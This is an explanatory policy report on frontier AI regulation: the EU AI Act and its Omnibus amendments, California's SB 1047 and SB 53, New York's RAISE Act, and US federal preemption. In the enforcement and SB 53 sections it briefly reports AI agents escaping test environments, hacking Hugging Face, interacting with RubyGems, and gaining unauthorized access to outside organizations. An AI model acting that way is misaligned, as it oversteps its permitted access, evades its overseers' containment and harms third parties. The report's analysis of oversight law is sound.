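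The three governments lost on the main point when negotiators agreed in December 2023 on binding duties backed by fines. The Act entered into force in August 2024. France did get some relief for its developers. The Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they are in the top tier, and it reserves the heaviest duties for models much larger than any Mistral had released by then. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which some members of Parliament resented because Mistral had been presented to them as an independent European champion.

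### Duties on the most capable models

Developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk," its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm WSGR, says developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Act doesn't go as far as the licensing that Altman proposed to the Senate. California and New York have since passed laws with some similar duties.

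The law presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on over 15 trillion tokens, which gives nearly 4 × 10^25. A developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is just as capable.

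Because these duties are broad, a code of practice spells out how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to decide in advance which risks they would consider unacceptable and, in most cases, to let outside evaluators test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code that summer. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

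Signing the code was voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it complies. Signing required less change from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had already published safety policies that resembled parts of the code, so their support for it is weaker evidence of willingness to accept new limits than it may seem.

### The calls for a pause

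The industry kept lobbying after the Act passed. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, used the EU's lobbying register to calculate that technology companies and their associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million two years earlier. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. These totals come from the companies' own declarations and cover every digital issue, including competition and content moderation. The €151 million exceeds the $109 million that Bloomberg Government counted for the technology industry in Washington in 2025, though the two counts define the industry differently.

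In early July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted to postpone both the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due within weeks. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. About a week later, Mistral announced that it would sign the code of practice.

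The Trump administration also objected to Europe's digital rules in general. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness guided much of the Commission's work, called for a pause on the next set of high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, with a fixed limit on the delay.

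### What the Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council did so on June 29. The European Union published the new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in its official journal on July 24, nine days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The table combines the Act's original dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

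| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
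| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus weakened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough to use it, only to take measures to support such learning. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which takes some AI in products out of the high-risk class. Legislators did add a ban, in force since December 2, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

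The Omnibus left the frontier duties intact and gave more authority to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. The office was already solely responsible for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus added supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. EU legislators urged the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent expert staff but didn't provide either themselves.

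The high-risk rules probably fared worse because they affect far more companies. Banks, manufacturers and employers across Europe would have had to comply with them, and many could complain to a member of Parliament or a minister. The frontier duties apply to a few developers, most of them American, and much of European industry had no reason to fight on their behalf. Olson's theory predicts that a small group with a lot at stake will organize best, but here the larger coalition got more of what it wanted.

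Once the Act passed, its rules were also harder to remove than a proposal, because they would apply if legislators did nothing. Opponents of the high-risk rules had to get a new law through Parliament and the Council before August 2026, when the rules were due to apply. They succeeded, but a dispute over product rules held up the agreement in April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. By contrast, the Commission was able to abandon its 2022 proposal for a separate directive to help people sue over harm from AI in 2025 without a vote in Parliament.

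### Whether companies had a case

Supporters of the delay say that companies couldn't comply with rules whose technical details didn't exist. The Act leaves much of the detail to standards, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Some countries had also been slow to set up the authorities meant to supervise the rules.

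That is a good argument for some delay, and it would hold even if no company had lobbied. But companies were also involved in writing the missing standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee responsible came from companies or consultancies. This doesn't show that they stalled on purpose, since standards take years in any industry and the committee needed their expertise.

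The argument is weaker for frontier models. When the chief executives wrote their letter, the code of practice was two months late and the duties were a month away, so their complaint was fair. The code came out a week later, and the Act already gave developers a year before anyone could fine them. Some uncertainty remains, because the Commission has still not requested standards for general-purpose models, and following the code doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

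People who wanted a lighter Act were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, which criticizes the Act as overregulation, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gained time. If the high-risk rules still look unworkable in 2027, companies can cite the first delay as a precedent for another.

### Enforcement by December 2026

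Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and require developers to reduce risks. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it recalled from the European market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and describes its approach before then as very cooperative. The European Commission still calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. Such talks may fix problems faster than a lawsuit would, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the office has persuaded a company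 or given way to it.

The office's first hard cases involved AI agents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI had also failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

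Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that using the office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions." The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. If courts side with the companies, the Act will bind frontier developers least during internal testing, when these accidents happened.

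A Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That was an exaggeration, because most high-risk rules had been postponed and the AI Office had not opened a formal case against any model developer. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the office was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but that the Commission must give it political backing, money and technical staff.

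## California's and New York's frontier AI safety bills

States passed the first American laws to bind frontier developers. California's legislature passed a strong bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a much lighter one in 2025. New York's legislature also passed a strong bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to weaken it. Lawmakers drafted each bill knowing what the industry had said about earlier ones, so comparing the texts gives a good idea of what that opposition changed.

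### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Its computing threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harms." The bill defined these as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and similarly serious harms. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's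 compliance every year.

The attorney general could seek penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation.

Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed it. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) called their opposition an "intense lobbying campaign." OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal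 government. Eight California members of Congress also intervened, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes as unusual for a state bill.

Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to penalize developers only after something had gone wrong, to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care. Legislators accepted much of this in August. They replaced the division with a board inside an existing agency, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes, and limited civil penalties to violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply.

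Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain, and Anthropic never formally endorsed it. The company had sincere reasons to fear rigid rules, but the bill it got also gave the state less leverage over a developer with a careless safety plan. Anthropic's requests could be criticized for watering down the bill, as OpenAI's were in Brussels.

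The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. Both chambers passed the amended bill at the end of August, each by roughly three to one.

### The objections

Critics worried most about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) for anyone to download and alter. A developer can't switch off downloaded copies, and might stop releasing weights if it could be liable for what strangers did with them. The bill addressed part of this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. Also, anyone who trained a model further became responsible for the result if the training cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

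The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with a little over a third of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. But later open models would have exceeded that threshold, and if someone cheaply removed their safeguards, the original developer could still have been liable. The bill might well have discouraged companies from releasing their largest models openly.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that academic research would suffer. University labs weren't spending $100 million to train a model, so the duties would not have applied to them directly. But they do rely on open models from companies, so this objection is only as strong as the one about open models. New York's drafters later exempted academic research at accredited universities.

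Others objected to using size to measure danger. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they feared that the threshold would become obsolete, covering routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed in the statute. The critics were therefore right that the bill would not have covered a dangerous model trained for less than that. Supporters could answer that new abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models, and that a high threshold spares small companies.

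Opponents also complained that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for a technology without settled safety tests. Supporters replied that courts apply the same standard to other products and could apply it to AI without any new law.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes early on that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported his objection that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which could create a "false sense of security." He also said it did not account for whether companies used their models in high-risk settings.

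The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom's criticism that small models might be dangerous was also an argument for a broader law, which the companies wanted even less. Newsom's reference to the state's AI companies suggests that structural power played a part, but he could still have sincerely thought the bill was badly designed.

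### SB 53

Newsom then convened a group of experts, co-led by Li, which recommended in June 2025 that California focus on transparency. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would build the group's ideas into SB 53. The Senate had already passed a more modest version of the bill, on whistleblowers and public computing, by 37 to 0.

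Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarize the results when they release a model. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

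Legislators scaled back the bill in the last weeks "to address opposition concerns," according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.

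Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes these late changes. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger can't rely on it. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report that a company has broken the law, but a company can create a danger without breaking the law.

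Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI opposed the bill before it passed but welcomed it afterward, as did Meta. Like the EU's code of practice, the law required little change from companies that already had safety policies, and they could meet its reporting duty with the documents they issued alongside new models. It was also acceptable to companies that wanted a single national standard, because it bars California's cities from making their own rules for frontier models and lets the state accept compliance with suitable federal standards in place of its own.

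*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, acknowledges that the law makes companies legally accountable for their own commitments. This also gives companies an incentive to promise less.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, and AI super PACs later spent heavily on his race for Congress. Like SB 1047, the bill used computing power and cost to define whom it covered, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its drafters left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and new board, and they had already dropped audits from an earlier version.

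Technology companies and investors lobbied Hochul against the bill for the rest of the year. She signed it on December 19, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT.

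Legislators had agreed to amend the law, and Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely follows SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York still goes further than California in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write and enforce rules. But the act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

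### What the changes cost

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10^26 operations, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
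| Testing | Required, for risk of critical harm | Developer describes its own approach and publishes results | Required, with records of tests | Much as in SB 53 |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Liability to the state | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | For breaking disclosure duties or its own framework | For violations, including of the release ban | For breaking disclosure duties or its own framework |
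| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

The most important provision lost from SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act was the release ban, which would have let a state act against a company that released a model despite strong evidence of danger. The laws that replaced them allow a company to release such a model if it discloses the risk and its own framework permits the release.

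With the audits gone, officials depend mainly on what developers tell them. A company might overlook a flaw in its own tests, or be reluctant to look for one. SB 53 prohibits false statements but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has few customers falls below the revenue threshold for the full set of duties. In California it must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The penalties are small for companies that are fully covered. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. Bad publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine would.

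### The first test of SB 53

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Pho, California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The hack might have qualified, although OpenAI could have argued that it did not make mass casualties more likely. Wiener says Newsom should have signed the original bill.

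*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI became the first major lab to call for changes to the law, asking California to extend it to models still in training or testing. OpenAI wanted a narrow rule for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The rule would close the gap that OpenAI's own models had revealed, but it wouldn't restore audits or the release ban.

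California has apparently not penalized any developer under SB 53. The first anonymized summary of incident reports is due by January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports the state has received. New York's RAISE Act has not taken effect, so the state can't enforce it yet.

### Pressure or better drafting

Winshell (2025) argues in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California traded away safety and liability provisions under pressure from the industry. The Assembly committee's own explanation of the late cuts supports this view, as does a comparison of the bill Newsom vetoed, SB 1047, with the one he signed, SB 53. In 2024 he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that narrows the main duties further. His stated objection therefore can't explain why he accepted SB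 53, but its lighter duties can.

The other reading is that drafters learned to write better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, argues that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. A law like SB 53 produces evidence they can use to write the next one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

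Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report and had helped lead Newsom's expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. SB 53 regulates both companies. Their moves don't refute the argument, which many people without such ties accept.

Requiring a company to publish a framework and follow it makes sense when nobody knows which tests will matter in two years. But that uncertainty doesn't explain a tenfold cut in penalties or the exclusion of contractors, and the narrow definition of an incident worked against the law's purpose of gathering evidence. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the record shows what the industry wanted and that legislators granted some of it, but it can't prove that the public would have been better off with SB 1047, which might have driven open models away or tied developers to poor safety tests.

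### Stronger laws in 2026

Illinois went beyond transparency in 2026 when it enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California lawmakers had given up the same provision less than a year earlier. OpenAI endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

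In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards.

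Nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules, including a "kill switch" and mandatory outside evaluation, two ideas from the bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after the summer's hacks and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. This supports Culpepper's argument that business loses some of its advantage when voters are paying attention, since Newsom moved toward stricter rules even though the industry had more money in 2026 than in 2024.

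The recommendations came out on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state itself would set baseline standards, and companies would have to submit to independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors, which goes beyond anything in SB 1047.

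None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026) reported on December 1 in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four legislators had drafted bills and that Newsom would issue an order to help agencies prepare for them. Newsom wants a special session of the legislature, which would let the laws take effect immediately, but the decision to call one will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law.

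## The campaign to override state AI laws

A single act of Congress could cancel the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with anything Becerra signs in 2027. Congress has put no comparable duties on developers, so these state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier models. A company that dislikes regulation would therefore benefit more from preemption than from almost anything else it could lobby for. Unlike weakening a California bill, preemption changes the rules in all fifty states and covers bills that nobody has drafted yet.

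Fifty legislatures give supporters of regulation many chances to win. If ten states each had a 10 percent chance of passing a stronger law in a given year, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The real figure would be lower, because the same events and lobbyists affect all ten states. But one large state may be enough, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model just for California. A full federal override would reduce that chance to zero and leave Congress as the only route to a stronger law.

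An override would also be hard to undo, because the bias toward existing policy that Baumgartner and colleagues found, which now protects state laws, would protect the override once it passed.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States and cities could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, says the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing."

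Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that states feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and so get in the way of a national law, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He wanted a moratorium before this happened with AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that voters expected Congress to rein in technology companies, "not to give them blanket immunity."

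The House passed the whole bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly lobbied for the moratorium, and OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption two months before the vote. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* that ten years was too long for a technology changing so fast, although he accepted that a federal transparency standard could later supersede state laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected.

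Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared it would override her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

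The opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. The measure's supporters knew by then that they had lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Days earlier, the five-year version seemed to have a real chance, and it might have passed if one senator had stayed with the deal.

### The defense bill and the executive order

By November, Republicans were circulating preemption language again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to act. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote against the idea, and prominent Republicans such as Florida Governor Ron DeSantis opposed it. The leaders never released an agreed text. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure, and negotiators left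 it out.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on other kinds of pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left in a federal broadband program after they had paid for new connections. The order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state AI rules.

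California had the most to lose from the campaign to override state AI laws. It had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

### What the order has achieved

The order's clearest success may be in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed an AI Act meant to prevent algorithms from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

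The lawsuits probably led Colorado to weaken the act sooner, but Polis had criticized it from the day he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025. They might have weakened it without any federal pressure.

In Minnesota, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. In August, a federal judge was still considering whether to suspend the law (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it uncertain whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

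Neither case concerns a frontier safety law. The Justice Department has apparently not sued over SB 53, though the order objects to laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Lawyers could try that argument against SB 53, but they would have a harder time without a federal statute to cite. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

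The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Colorado had already replaced the act by then. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and a policy statement would not bind the courts in any case.

The administration has apparently not withheld broadband money from any state because of its AI laws. But the threat may have deterred legislators from introducing bills, and nobody can count those. Political pressure of this kind works best on a president's own party. In February 2026, the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and the bill failed.

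The order has not stopped the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning. Illinois passed the country's first requirement for independent audits of frontier developers that spring. Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite the order, although the order may have contributed to the weakening she obtained.

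### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." It would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their powers over child protection, data center zoning and their own use of AI. It recommended against creating a new federal regulator. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." Congress has not enacted the framework, which would free frontier developers from state rules and subject them to few federal ones.

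The bargaining changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan, who had attacked the moratorium a year earlier, said Mythos had persuaded her to work with him. On June 4, they and four colleagues released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

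Under the draft's main provisions, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic risks, and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

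Each developer would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with $15 million now, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department, so enforcement could continue if an administration lost interest in them.

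In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, and victims could still sue under ordinary product liability law.

### How much the June draft would override

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and "preempt" others, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself doesn't distinguish between the two groups. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an early account in the Washington Examiner, said the draft would leave the Illinois law in place. Informed readers thus disagree about whether the draft cancels the Illinois law, and judges would have to decide.

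Bullock expects courts to read the clause broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," but courts interpreting similar wording have usually asked what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, and a federal statute barred states from adding their own slaughterhouse rules. The 2023 pork case shows how much difference a preemption clause makes. That case also involved a California rule on selling meat, but the rule did not conflict with a federal statute of this kind.

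By the same reasoning, a chatbot safety law aimed at companies that operate chatbots might count as regulating development if those companies could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly cancel a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many states' chatbot laws for children. He thinks the larger loss would be the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more dangerous. He considers the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed for frontier safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed this clause.

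The bargain drew wide opposition. Brad Carson, president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake," and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Civil rights groups objected that the draft ignored discrimination by AI systems, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). On June 16, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to drop the override. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

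Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described House Democrats as divided between compromise and sweeping regulation. Their party's AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

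### The July and September versions

After taking seven weeks of comments, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws on child safety and on companies that merely use AI would stand. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

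The narrower override had no end date, however. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed a new power for the government to halt a model's deployment, but objected that states would lose their authority immediately while the market for auditors would take years to develop. It also criticized the bill for letting companies make the initial decision about whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of early September.

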